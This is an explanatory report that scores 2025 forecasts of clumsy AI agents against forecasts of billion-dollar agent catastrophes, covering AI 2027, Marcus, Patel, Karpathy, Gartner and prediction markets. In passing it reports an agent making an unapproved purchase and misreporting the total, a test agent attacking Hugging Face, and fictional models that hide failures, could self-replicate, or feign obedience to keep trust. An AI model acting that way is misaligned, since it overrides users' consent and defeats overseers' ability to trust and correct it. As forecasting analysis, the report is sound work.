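# Forecasts of clumsy but harmless AI agents versus forecasts of early agent catastrophes, scored against the record to late 2026

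## AI agents, forecasts, and how a forecast is judged

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment form, so that it can carry out multi-step tasks and act on computer systems by itself. In 2024 and 2025, as the first such products reached ordinary customers, some forecasters expected agents to be unreliable and mostly embarrassing. Others gave a non-negligible probability that an agent would cause serious damage by the end of 2026, usually defined as a billion dollars of losses or a hundred deaths in a single event. The record to early December 2026 is long enough to check both predictions, but any verdict on the second is provisional because its deadline is still some weeks away.

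### What an agent does

An AI agent runs in a loop. The software gives the model the current state of its environment (a web page, a folder of code), the model produces an action, and the software carries it out and returns the result to the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the loop as ending when the agent has reached its goal or used up its budget. A typical chatbot of 2023 returned text and stopped, and a person had to act on that text for it to change anything in the world.

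By 2025 developers were selling several kinds of agents. Coding agents edited a company's programs on instruction, research agents searched the web for half an hour and wrote up what they found, and browsing agents operated websites. OpenAI released Operator, a browsing agent, in January 2025 at $200 a month. According to Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent*, the model received screenshots of a browser window and responded with mouse and keyboard actions, so it needed no special connection to the site.

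The line between a chatbot with search and an agent is a convention. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) drew it with four tests. The system must do most of a task without its user's help, make at least three tool calls on its own to carry out a high-level instruction, have write access to a computer so that it can change things as well as read them, and cope with vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks. Thirty products passed these tests and further tests of importance and public availability. Of these, 24 were released or received a major agent upgrade in 2024 or 2025.

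For *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025), Geoffrey Fowler spent a week giving Operator chores. One was to look in his Comcast account for a cheaper internet plan. Operator paused so that he could type in his password, searched for about two minutes, and reported a plan at $13 a month. It had missed a minus sign, and the $13 was actually the saving. When Fowler asked for the full price, Operator gave the correct total and found in the small print that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period.

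In a worse case, Fowler asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. It found some for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then went to the grocery service Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19, or $31.43 with a tip and fees. Fowler had never asked it to buy anything, but it charged the credit card he had stored on Instacart and then reported the wrong total. OpenAI had designed Operator to get the user's confirmation before any purchase, and told the newspaper that the agent had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

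A chatbot given the same request might have recommended the wrong shop, and Fowler would have lost a minute. Staufer and colleagues write that chatbots often do harm when a user acts on their output, whereas agents can do harm directly. With an agent, the person who could have stopped an error before it took effect is absent or not watching. The error can overwrite a file, send a message to a customer or spend money, and some of these actions can't be undone. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a post on the legal blog Inside Privacy, relays a similar warning from the report that greater autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm.

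Most failures are still harmless. Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, mentions a run in which ChatGPT Agent, another OpenAI product, spent fourteen minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu, wasting time and electricity. The unapproved egg purchase did cost the buyer a small amount of money, and Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, still treats unapproved purchases as an open gap in agent payment systems.

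When Operator bought Fowler's eggs, it was a deployed agent, meaning one that a customer or company uses for ordinary work. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, classifies the purchase as unintentional and post-deployment, which makes it a mishap, meaning harm that an agent did without anyone instructing it to. A test agent runs inside an evaluation, a training run or a developer's internal research, but it can still reach the outside world. In July 2026, Scientific American reported, an agent in OpenAI's testing environment attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Eighteen months earlier, METR (2025) had argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that merely possessing a powerful model or using it internally can put the public at risk.

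The distinction affects grading because many forecasts concern only one of the two. A prediction about the personal assistants that people will buy is graded only on deployed agents, so an escape from a laboratory doesn't count for or against it. A prediction that "an AI" will cause a disaster may cover both.

### Stories and probabilities

A scenario forecast is one detailed story of how events may go. The best-known example in this field is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and two co-authors published in April 2025. It has a chapter on "Stumbling Agents". A probability forecast is a stated chance that a defined event will happen by a stated date.

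A scenario is easy to mistake for a forecast, because a confident story reads like a claim that its contents are likely. *AI 2027* was presented as "one of many possible futures". Scott Alexander, who co-wrote it, was more specific in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The year 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode, or single most likely year, for an explosive speed-up of AI research. His median, the year by which he thought the speed-up as likely as not to have happened, had already moved to 2028, and others on the team had even later medians. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

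Detail lowers the odds further. If a story has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%. A forecaster can therefore expect most parts of a story to be right and still expect the story as a whole to fail, so the fair way to grade a scenario is claim by claim. Silence in a scenario is also weak evidence, because a story with no billion-dollar accident in it gives no probability for such an accident. *AI 2027* does invite a stricter reading of its early chapters. It states that it aims for predictive accuracy and that its forecast through 2026 is "substantially more grounded" than the rest, because that part extends measured trends.

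Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman propose combining scenario planning with probability forecasts in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. They argue that scenario planning lets people rehearse different futures without learning which is likelier, while probability forecasts supply the odds but only on questions too narrow to be of much use alone. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) also favour a combination in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, but they report that several commentators doubted it would work under deep uncertainty, where there may be no meaningful odds to state. This doubt has some force for forecasts of agent catastrophes, because no agent had caused a billion-dollar accident when people began estimating the probability of one, so they had no past frequency to start from. A numerical forecast is still useful because others can score it.

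### Deciding whether it happened

The forecast "AI agents will cause a disaster soon" can never be proved wrong, because nobody has specified how large a disaster must be or when "soon" ends. Resolution criteria are the written rules that settle such matters in advance. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast dated questions, calls them "the backbone of any forecasting question". It also uses a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which a question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event takes place. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" does poorly on this test, because even a clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as a goal.

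A better version of the disaster forecast might read: "Before 1 January 2027, an AI agent causes at least $1 billion of damage in a single event, according to a government body or a major news agency." It has a threshold, a deadline and a source. Suppose that in November 2026 an agent wipes a logistics company's records. The company puts its loss at $700 million, and in March 2027 its auditors raise the figure to $1.1 billion. The forecast is wrong on the first estimate but right on the second, provided that the deadline applies to the event and not to the report. A careful author would specify which date counts, and also how to divide the blame if a human administrator had switched off the backups.

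Real questions have the same problem. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, wrote in *Review of past predictions* at the start of 2025 that the year might well bring a large-scale cyberattack in which generative AI played an important causal role. Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* turned this into a question with a deadline of 31 December 2025, and at one point the forecast was 19%. The deadline is exact, but "large-scale" and "important causal role" are vague, and unless the fine print defines them, two honest judges could resolve the question in opposite ways.

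Strict criteria can also give misleading results. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the question resolved No because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. Anyone grading forecasts of agent damage has to check whether the rules describe the event people cared about.

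### How one person can hold both views

The forecasts "agents will mostly bungle tasks in 2025" and "there is a 30% chance of a billion-dollar accident by the end of 2026" are compatible, because the first is about the usual outcome of a task and the second is about the worst outcome among a very large number of tasks. Someone who gives the accident a 30% chance also gives a 70% chance that it won't happen, and so thinks it probably won't.

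Some invented figures show how the two are compatible. Suppose customers give agents 100 million tasks a month and the agents bungle three in ten, or 360 million a year. Suppose also that one bungled task in a billion causes a billion-dollar loss. The expected number of such losses in a year is then 0.36, and if they occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.36), or about 30%. Almost every failure would then be as harmless as the drop-down menu, and the 30% forecast would also be correct. Nobody knows the true rate of such losses per bungled task, and years of watching agents fumble errands would reveal little about it.

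*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents break constraints separately from how severe the breaches are. It tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Its safety score is 1 − P(violation) × E(severity given a violation), which falls as breaches become more frequent or more severe on average. The paper leaves this score out of its overall reliability figure because averaging would conceal an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. Forecasts of clumsy agents are mainly about how often things go wrong, while forecasts of serious damage are about the most severe breaches.

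Marcus came close to holding both views in one list of predictions. He predicted with high confidence that agents would be "far from reliable" throughout 2025, except possibly in very narrow uses, and he marked his cyberattack prediction as low confidence. He is an imperfect example because a cyberattack that criminals carry out with AI's help is not an accident caused by an agent.

The views are not fully independent either. If agents are clumsy enough, companies will keep them away from anything valuable, and the chance of a major accident falls. *AI 2027* described the personal assistants of 2025 as struggling to find widespread use, which would limit the harm. It also described many companies fitting agents into their work anyway, which would increase it. In a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from the summer of 2025, which Staufer and colleagues cite, 62% were at least experimenting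 with agents. The two camps could therefore differ on how much access companies would give to tools they knew were unreliable. They would also differ if someone in the first camp predicted that agents would be harmless as well as clumsy, and put the chance of a billion-dollar accident at, say, 2%.

### From forecast to score

The first step in comparing the forecasts with events is to state each claim so that it could turn out false. A probability forecast's resolution criteria mostly do this. A scenario has to be split into separate sentences, much as Agachi and her co-authors break their scenarios into observable signals and then write a question for each. The claim that "Agents are impressive in theory but unreliable in practice" needs some measure of unreliability before anyone can mark it right or wrong.

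Any list of agent incidents includes only those that somebody disclosed. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 agent-related records from 2022 to 2026. In 336 of them, a generative AI system was involved and the agent itself acted, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. That 24% is a share of published incidents, not of agent runs or even agent failures, because the registry doesn't count runs in which nothing happened, and a bungled restaurant booking seldom gets a record. Companies may also leave costly failures undisclosed. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries they tried to fill in for their thirty agents.

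Matching incidents to claims takes judgement. The egg purchase supports a claim that agents botch errands but is irrelevant to a claim with a billion-dollar threshold. The attack on Hugging Face was real and serious, but a test agent carried it out, so whether it counts towards a forecast of damage depends on the forecast's wording. Each claim in a scenario then gets a verdict in words, and each probability gets a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated chance and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower Brier scores are better.

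A single event shows little about who judged the odds well. Suppose one forecaster gave a billion-dollar accident a 30% chance of happening within the year, another gave it 2%, and no such accident happened. The first had given that outcome 70% and the second 98%, so the result favours the second by a factor of only 1.4. An accident would have favoured the first by a factor of 15.

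## Forecasts that agents would be unreliable but harmless

The best-known forecasts of clumsy agents date from 2025, and none of the forecasters wrote that agents would be harmless. *AI 2027* came closest, in one sentence about how extreme the incidents of late 2025 would be. The other forecasters predicted that agents would be unreliable and either did not mention damage or warned of it.

### The scenario's text for 2025

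*AI 2027* opens its chapter on mid-2025 with the world's first glimpse of AI agents. Companies advertise them as personal assistants for chores such as ordering a burrito or adding up a month's expenses in a spreadsheet. The agents ask users to confirm purchases. According to a footnote, most people at first won't let an agent buy anything unsupervised, and small automatic purchases become normal only over the next few years. The assistants are more advanced than Operator but still "struggle to get widespread usage".

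In its footnotes, AI 2027 forecast that mid-2025 agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, compared with 38% for Operator and 70% for a typical skilled non-expert. Its "stumbling" agents would therefore score only five points below the human score and still fail about one basic task in three. A good test score doesn't refute the claim that agents bungle tasks, because AI 2027 predicted both.

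In the AI 2027 scenario, coding and research agents begin to transform their professions in 2025, away from public attention. The AIs of 2024 could turn bullet points into emails and simple requests into working code, but those of 2025 work more like employees. Coding agents take instructions through Slack or Teams and make substantial changes by themselves, sometimes saving hours or even days. AI 2027 forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software.

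In the passage that gives the chapter its title, the agents are impressive in theory and in hand-picked examples but "in practice unreliable", and AI Twitter is full of stories about tasks they hilariously bungled. The better agents are expensive, and the best performance costs hundreds of dollars a month, but many companies still find ways to use them.

The price claim was easy to get right. When the scenario appeared on 3 April 2025, OpenAI's top plan already cost $200 a month and Devin, a coding agent, cost $500, so only a fall in prices could have made the claim wrong. The line about hilarious failures is a weaker prediction of harmlessness than it looks, since a failure that is funny to read about can still be expensive for the person affected.

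The late-2025 chapter describes Agent-1, a model that the fictional company OpenBrain is developing internally. Training it to write code and browse the web also makes it "a good hacker", and it could substantially help terrorists design bioweapons. OpenBrain assures the government that the model will refuse malicious requests. The danger in this passage is misuse by people. The model's own faults are milder. It flatters researchers and, in a few rigged demonstrations, hides evidence that it failed at a task.

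The authors wrote next that in real deployment there are "no longer any incidents so extreme" as those of 2023 and 2024. Their examples were Google's Gemini chatbot telling a user to die and the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney. A footnote explains that those incidents were interesting because the users didn't seem to have encouraged them, and adds that people who try will still get AIs to say all sorts of things in 2025. Therefore, neither an outburst that a user deliberately provoked nor anything that a test agent did counts against the claim.

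Both examples are things a chatbot said, so the claim is hard to apply to agents. An agent that deletes a customer's database without being told to costs more money than a message telling a student to die, but the message is more disturbing, and the scenario gives no scale for comparing them. The claim may cover only what AIs say, in which case it doesn't apply to agent damage. In a scenario about agents, it seems more natural to read it as covering everything a deployed AI does, which would make it the one place where the scenario predicts that agents won't misbehave badly. Even then, the claim is about shocking behaviour in late 2025 and sets no threshold in dollars or deaths.

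### Accidents in the chapters on 2026 and January 2027

No agent causes an accident in any of the three chapters on 2026. In early 2026 OpenBrain's executives worry about security because they fear China will steal Agent-1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In mid-2026 China's leaders pool the country's AI research, and its intelligence agencies plan the theft. By late 2026 the stock market has risen 30%, the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington amid fears for their jobs.

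The agents are still clumsy in 2026, though less so. OpenBrain releases Agent-1, which is more reliable than its predecessor but bad at long tasks, even simple ones such as beating a video game it hasn't played before. The authors compare it to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. They also predicted that it would score 80% on OSWorld and 85% on Cybench, a test of hacking. The Cybench figure, they wrote, would match a top professional team on tasks that take such a team four hours. (They equated the 80% on OSWorld with a skilled non-expert, whom they had put at 70% in the earlier footnote, so "human level" is a poor threshold for grading this claim.)

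The scenario never explains why no accidents happen, though a scatterbrained assistant with professional-level hacking skills, on sale to the public, seems likely to cause some. The authors may have thought accidents unlikely, or they may have left them out, as they did with most model releases "for brevity". The forecast through 2026 relied on trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores, not accidents, so those trends don't show which explanation is right.

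AI 2027 first describes an agent that might survive outside the company in January 2027, when OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to "survive" and "replicate" if it escaped and wanted to. It could hack into AI servers, install copies of itself, avoid detection and use the servers as a base for pursuing any other goals it had. The tests measure only whether Agent-2 could do this, not whether it would want to, and how well it would do over the following weeks is "unknown and in doubt". OpenBrain decides not to release it publicly.

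No agent escapes in AI 2027 in January 2027. The first major security failure comes that February, when Chinese spies steal Agent-2. A later model, Agent-4, works against its makers but doesn't try to break out of its datacentre, because appearing obedient keeps their trust and lets it design its successor. The main danger in the scenario is capable systems that people trust too much, and accidents with clumsy agents play almost no part. If a real agent could break out and sustain itself well before January 2027, that would show that AI 2027 had dated the danger of escape too late.

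### What the sceptics meant by unreliable

Other forecasters were reacting to large promises from the industry. In January 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Financial Times that this would be the year AI could do what a PhD student or an early-career professional does. Around the same time, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. Seven months later, in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, Marcus (2025) compared both statements with his own prediction of 1 January that agents would be far from reliable.

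That prediction, from Marcus's *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, gives no failure rate and exempts "very narrow use cases". Agents did best at coding, so whether the prediction was right depends largely on whether coding counts as narrow. Marcus later wrote that agents "didn't turn out to be reliable" and counted sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for the year as correct. Someone who regards coding as the main use of agents could disagree.

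In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, wrote that he would bet against a forecast by two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken (Patel 2025). They had told him to expect reliable computer-using agents by the end of 2026. Their test was whether an agent could carry out the instruction "Go do my taxes". The agent would search its user's email, shopping orders and messages, chase missing invoices, decide which costs were business expenses, ask about doubtful cases and file the return.

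Patel gave three reasons. An agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, which slows training. Developers have no collection of recorded computer use comparable to the text on the internet. Even ideas that look simple in hindsight take a long time to get working; two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week. He expected "really cool" demonstrations in 2026 and 2027, so an impressive demonstration doesn't refute his forecast.

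Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early days and later led Tesla's self-driving team, gave the longest timescale. He preferred "decade of agents" to the industry phrase "year of agents". Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, names OpenAI's Greg Brockman as one of the people behind the earlier phrase. In Patel's October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy said he was thinking of an agent as an employee or intern. By that standard, he said, agents "just don't work" because they lack intelligence, can't use computers well enough and don't remember what people tell them. He estimated that fixing all this would take about ten years, but admitted that the figure was intuition from some fifteen years in the field.

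In the same conversation, Karpathy described the early agents as extremely impressive and said he used them daily. Willison (2025), who had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only the day before, noticed that Karpathy was using a different definition from his own. People could agree about what the tools did and still disagree about whether agents had arrived. Karpathy's claim is about agents that can replace an employee, so a product that only helps an employee doesn't count as evidence against it.

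### How widely they expected companies to use agents

Marcus predicted with medium confidence that companies would keep experimenting with AI in 2025 but remain tentative about putting it into full production. That caution would limit any damage. He was writing about AI in general, not agents in particular.

Gartner (2025), a firm that advises companies on technology, made a similar but distinct forecast in June 2025. It predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Its analyst Anushree Verma described most projects as early experiments or trials driven by hype. Gartner also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of firms claiming to sell agents really did, and that the rest were "agent washing", or relabelling chatbots and older automation software.

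A high cancellation rate is compatible with rapid growth. If companies start 1,000 projects and cancel 450, they still have 550 more agents at work than before. In the same release, Gartner predicted that by 2028 agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by themselves, up from none in 2024, and that a third of business software would include agentic AI, up from less than 1%. In a January 2025 poll of 3,412 people attending a Gartner webinar, 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agents and 42% said it had invested conservatively. These figures may be high, because people who attend a technology webinar are probably keener on technology than most.

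In August, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of business applications would have task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. In June it had predicted that only 33% would have agentic AI, and by a date more than a year later. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile unless "task-specific agents" is a looser category than "agentic AI". If it is, the August forecast could come true largely through the sort of modest product that Gartner had complained about in June.

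### What they wrote about damage

Marcus saw unreliability as a cause of harm. In the summer of 2025 he argued that each of the many steps in an agent's task is a chance for error, and that the accumulated errors can and sometimes do lead to "catastrophe". He gave no date or size for the catastrophe. His examples of blunders were deleting a database and inventing a calendar entry, so he may have meant something far smaller than a billion-dollar loss.

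Marcus also thought that agents were "grossly vulnerable" to attack, and cited a test by Andy Zou of Carnegie Mellon University and others in which attacks on even the most secure system succeeded 1.45% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have about a 77% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9855^100). Because he warned that criminals could hijack clumsy agents, Marcus is a poor representative of the view that clumsy agents are safe.

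Karpathy warned of more severe failures. He argued that a self-driving failure can injure someone, but that in software it is "almost unbounded how terrible something could be", giving the example of a leak of millions of people's Social Security numbers. He also compared reliability to a "march of nines", in which going from 90% to 99% takes as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%, and recalled that his team at Tesla had managed only two or three nines in about five years.

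Karpathy argued that good agents would take a long time to build because mistakes are so damaging, and he gave no probability that an agent would cause a disaster by any date. His argument implies that the number of failures may not fall as agents become more reliable. Two more nines of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.99%, cut the failure rate a hundredfold, but if people meanwhile delegate a hundred times as many tasks, just as many fail.

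Patel's June essay has nothing on damage by the agents of 2025 or 2026, though he called a misaligned superintelligence in 2028 "totally plausible" and thought it worth preparing for. Gartner came closest to the subject, but it mentioned "inadequate risk controls" only as a reason for cancelling projects. Its forecast doesn't distinguish between projects cancelled because an agent had wrecked something and projects that a cautious manager stopped before it could.

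### The claims in checkable form

Many of these claims lack the threshold needed to score them, so the last column of the table proposes one, though another grader might reasonably choose a different one. The dates for *AI 2027* are chapter headings rather than exact deadlines, so being off by a month or two shouldn't decide a verdict.

| Author | Date | Claim | Deadline | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
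| *AI 2027* | 3 April 2025 | Personal-assistant agents struggle to get widespread use | Mid-2025 | A large share of ordinary computer users regularly give them chores |
| *AI 2027* | 3 April 2025 | Agents score 65% on OSWorld and 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | The best published scores are clearly different |
| *AI 2027* | 3 April 2025 | Coding agents work more like employees and make substantial changes by themselves | Mid-2025 | Programmers still use them mainly to suggest a few lines at a time |
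| *AI 2027* | 3 April 2025 | Agents are unreliable in practice, and stories of funny failures are common | Mid-2025 | General-purpose agents finish ordinary errands almost every time without correction |
| *AI 2027* | 3 April 2025 | The best performance costs hundreds of dollars a month | Mid-2025 | The best agents are available for much less than $200 a month |
| *AI 2027* | 3 April 2025 | Deployed AIs cause no incident as extreme as those of 2023–2024, leaving out those that users prompted | Late 2025 | One unprompted incident of at least equal gravity |
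| *AI 2027* | 3 April 2025 | The leading model is a good hacker, with 85% on Cybench soon after | Late 2025; early 2026 for the score | Leading models fail hacking tasks that skilled professionals complete, or score well below 85% |
| *AI 2027* | 3 April 2025 | An agent might be able to survive and replicate if it escaped | January 2027 | Tests show the ability much earlier, or still don't show it by then |
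| Marcus | 1 January 2025 | Agents are far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow uses | End of 2025 | Agents work dependably across several broad kinds of task |
| Patel | June 2025 | No reliable computer-using agent of the "Go do my taxes" kind | End of 2026 | An agent on general sale dependably gathers the records and files the return, asking only about doubtful cases |
| Gartner | 25 June 2025 | Companies cancel over 40% of agent projects | End of 2027 | A representative survey finds that they cancelled 40% or fewer |
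| Gartner | 26 August 2025 | 40% of business applications have task-specific agents | End of 2026 | A count of business applications finds a clearly smaller share |
| Karpathy, in Patel's interview | October 2025 | Agents that can stand in for an employee or intern take about a decade | About 2035 | Companies routinely use agents in place of such staff many years earlier |

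## Forecasts that agents would cause serious damage by 2026

Most forecasts of serious damage by the end of 2026 came from websites where volunteers put probabilities on dated questions. None of the probabilities for a catastrophe by then reached 50%, and some came from fewer than ten people. Most of the questions covered AI in general, not only agents. People who made predictions in words were either tentative about a catastrophe or confident about something much smaller.

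### Prices on a billion-dollar event

The main market on this subject was *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* on Manifold, a website where users bet play money on questions that other users write. Users trade shares in an outcome, and the site displays the share price as a probability. In this market, they bet on whether AI would cause a single event with at least $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths, with deadlines at the end of each year from 2025 to 2030.

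On 7 April 2025, the price on Manifold was 15% for such an event by the end of 2025 and 34% by the end of 2026. Both prices were unchanged on 12 July but had fallen to 8% and 25% by 30 October.

The prices are cumulative, so the 34% for the end of 2026 includes the 15% for 2025. In July the traders gave a 19% chance to a first event in 2026, and in October 17%. Seven of the nine points lost by October were for 2025, which was nearly over, and the traders' view of 2026 hardly changed. If 2025 ended without an event, the October prices implied a chance of about 18% for 2026 (17 divided by 92), compared with 22% in July.

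These figures are imprecise. The market had only 70 traders in April and July and 71 in October, and the price for 2025 stayed at 15% from April to July although no such event happened. A trader who thought 15% was right in April and assumed a constant risk would have lowered the estimate to about 10% by mid-July, because less of the year remained. The July prices for later years were also odd, at 53% for a disaster by the end of 2028, 55% by the end of 2029 and 71% by the end of 2030. Taken literally, they implied a 2% chance that the first disaster would come in 2029 and a 16% chance that it would come in 2030. Traders had more likely neglected to correct the 2029 price than expected so little risk that year.

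Smaller markets had worse problems, including inconsistent prices. In early 2025, prices on one series of Manifold questions implied a 56% chance of an AI disaster killing at least 10,000 people before 2029, but only a 55% chance of one killing at least 1,000. The second probability can't be lower than the first, because any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000. Manifold says its forecasts are within four percentage points of the true probability on average, but a site-wide average is weak evidence of accuracy for a market with few traders and an unprecedented event.

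### What the billion-dollar market counts

The market's creator valued each death at $10 million, so 100 deaths would be enough on their own, as would 40 deaths plus $600 million in other damage. All of the harm has to come from one event, so ten accidents costing $200 million each wouldn't count, even though they would total $2 billion.

The event must result directly from an AI's decisions, actions or output, and must be something that wouldn't have happened without the AI. The creator ruled out ordinary software bugs and simple single-purpose models, such as those for speech recognition. Stock market swings generally don't count either, whether a company's shares fall because its AI said something embarrassing or the whole market crashes briefly and recovers. Without this rule, traders could have argued that the threshold had already been passed in January 2025, when the popularity of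 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek wiped about $1 trillion off the value of technology shares.

The market covers more than agents. The creator's examples include the collapse of a building that an AI designed and a chatbot that persuades 100 people to kill themselves, neither of which requires the AI to operate a computer system. Deliberate attacks can also count. When a user asked about a person who orders an AI to cause a disaster, the creator replied that the event counts if the person leaves the details to the AI, but not if the person plans it and uses the AI as a research assistant. The creator had earlier said that a bomb terrorists built with ChatGPT's help would count if it was a new type with a much bigger explosion, but not if they could have built it from a manual.

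The treatment of human supervision matters more for agents, because the same faulty code could settle the market as yes or no depending on whether a programmer had approved it first. One user suggested that the event might already have happened, if ChatGPT had written the bug in the CrowdStrike security software that crashed computers around the world in 2024. The market's creator was reluctant to blame an AI for code that a person had reviewed, edited and submitted, but thought the answer would be a clear yes if people had failed to check on the AI when their contract required it.

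The 34% price is best read as a ceiling on the chance of a billion-dollar mishap by an agent. Such a mishap would almost certainly count, but an AI-led attack or a collapsed building would too, so traders must have given the mishap alone less than 34%, if they were consistent. How much less is unknown, because traders didn't have to say which event they were betting on. The rules also don't distinguish between deployed agents and test agents.

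The creator planned to resolve a year as N/A, which cancels the bets, if it had a borderline event but no clear one. After a user objected that this would wipe out profits traders had already made, the creator offered to try to reach a definite yes or no, with 50% as a possible fallback. The creator alone decides what counts, but promised not to bet.

### Metaculus and the longer deadline

On Metaculus, forecasters submit probabilities instead of betting, and the site publishes the median. Its question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* has a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in 2021 dollars, almost the same as the Manifold market's, but defines the cause more narrowly. The AI has to behave unexpectedly, so disasters that somebody ordered or that happened because people neglected to monitor the system don't count.

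The forecast was 75% when 135 people had taken part and 80% in October 2025, when 141 had. The mean of the 135 forecasts was 64%, well below the median, so some people must have given much lower figures.

The 75% forecast covers the period to the end of 2031, so it implies a lower chance of disaster by the end of 2026. If the risk were the same every year from the start of 2025, 75% over seven years would mean about 33% by the end of 2026 (1 − 0.25^(2/7)), and 80% would mean about 37%. These figures are close to Manifold's 34%, though some of the agreement must be luck, since Manifold also counts deliberate attacks. A constant risk is also a doubtful assumption. Anyone who expects AI to become more capable and to control more would put most of the danger in the later years, which would lower the implied figure for 2026.

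Thirty-six Metaculus forecasters gave a median probability of 25% to a larger malfunction before 2032, one causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage. By October 2025 the median was 40% among 41 forecasters. With so few people, a handful of new or revised forecasts could account for the whole change.

The Metaculus community gave low odds to at least one kind of AI disaster. In May 2023, dschwarz and will_aldred asked in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023) whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters put the chance at 1% or less, and the question resolved No. Its conditions were harder to meet than the malfunction question's in most respects, because it covered only infrastructure, G20 countries and attacks. Forecasts made late in a question's life are also low partly because little time is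 left.

### Very thin markets

Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, wrote a set of questions in 2024 for readers to test their foresight about AI. A user copied one of them, about the worst harm that AI systems will cause within any three days by 2027, into the Manifold market *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*. Only three people traded on it. They put 64% on the lowest band, under 100 deaths or $100 million, and 15% on the three bands from 1,000 deaths or $1 billion upward.

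The average of their forecasts was 142,000 deaths or $142 billion, although they thought the lowest band was by far the most likely. Most of that average comes from the 5% chance they gave the highest band, which has no upper limit. The rules also differ from those of the main market. Carlini valued a death at $1 million, a tenth of the figure in the billion-dollar market. Separate accidents within the three days count together, so all the deaths for which self-driving cars were at fault would go into one total. If an engineer reviews and approves an AI's design for a bridge, any collapse counts as the engineer's fault.

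The odds were also below 50% in a market with a threshold far lower than $1 billion. In April 2025 the 20 traders in Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* gave a 38% chance to a serious incident from "misaligned agent behavior" that year. "Serious" meant a death, a serious injury or more than $100,000 of damage. They gave a 40% chance to a cybersecurity incident with the same cause, such as a leak of sensitive data or the deletion of important data from a working system.

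The standard of proof may have kept these odds down. The creator required unambiguous proof that the AI had acted maliciously and intentionally, in pursuit of goals that neither its user nor its developer had given it. An agent that wiped a company's records out of confusion would not count, however much the records were worth. One user complained that such evidence is never unambiguous, and that the result would reveal more about the judge than about AI. The same traders gave a 68% chance to a cybersecurity incident caused by AI-written code, which required no proof of motive.

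### Predictions in words

Rob Toews, who writes about AI for Forbes, predicted without qualification that the first real AI safety incident would occur in 2025. His prediction, which appears in Manifold's *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur*, adds that the incident would most likely harm nobody. An AI might secretly copy itself to another server or hide its abilities during a test. Toews expected people to detect and stop it before it did any real damage, so he was predicting a warning shot, a mostly harmless incident that shows a larger danger. Fourteen traders put the chance that he would later judge himself right at 48%. One of them said he would have bet it down to 20% if somebody else had been judging by stricter criteria.

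Marcus described a far larger event and was much less sure of it. At the start of 2025, he wrote in a short Politico essay of the "small but very real possibility" that the year would see the worst cyberattack in history, perhaps with help from generative AI. Politico had asked 15 people for explosive scenarios, so he was responding to a request for unlikely events. Only three people contributed to the 19% forecast for his low-confidence prediction in Metaculus' *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays an important causal role* (2025).

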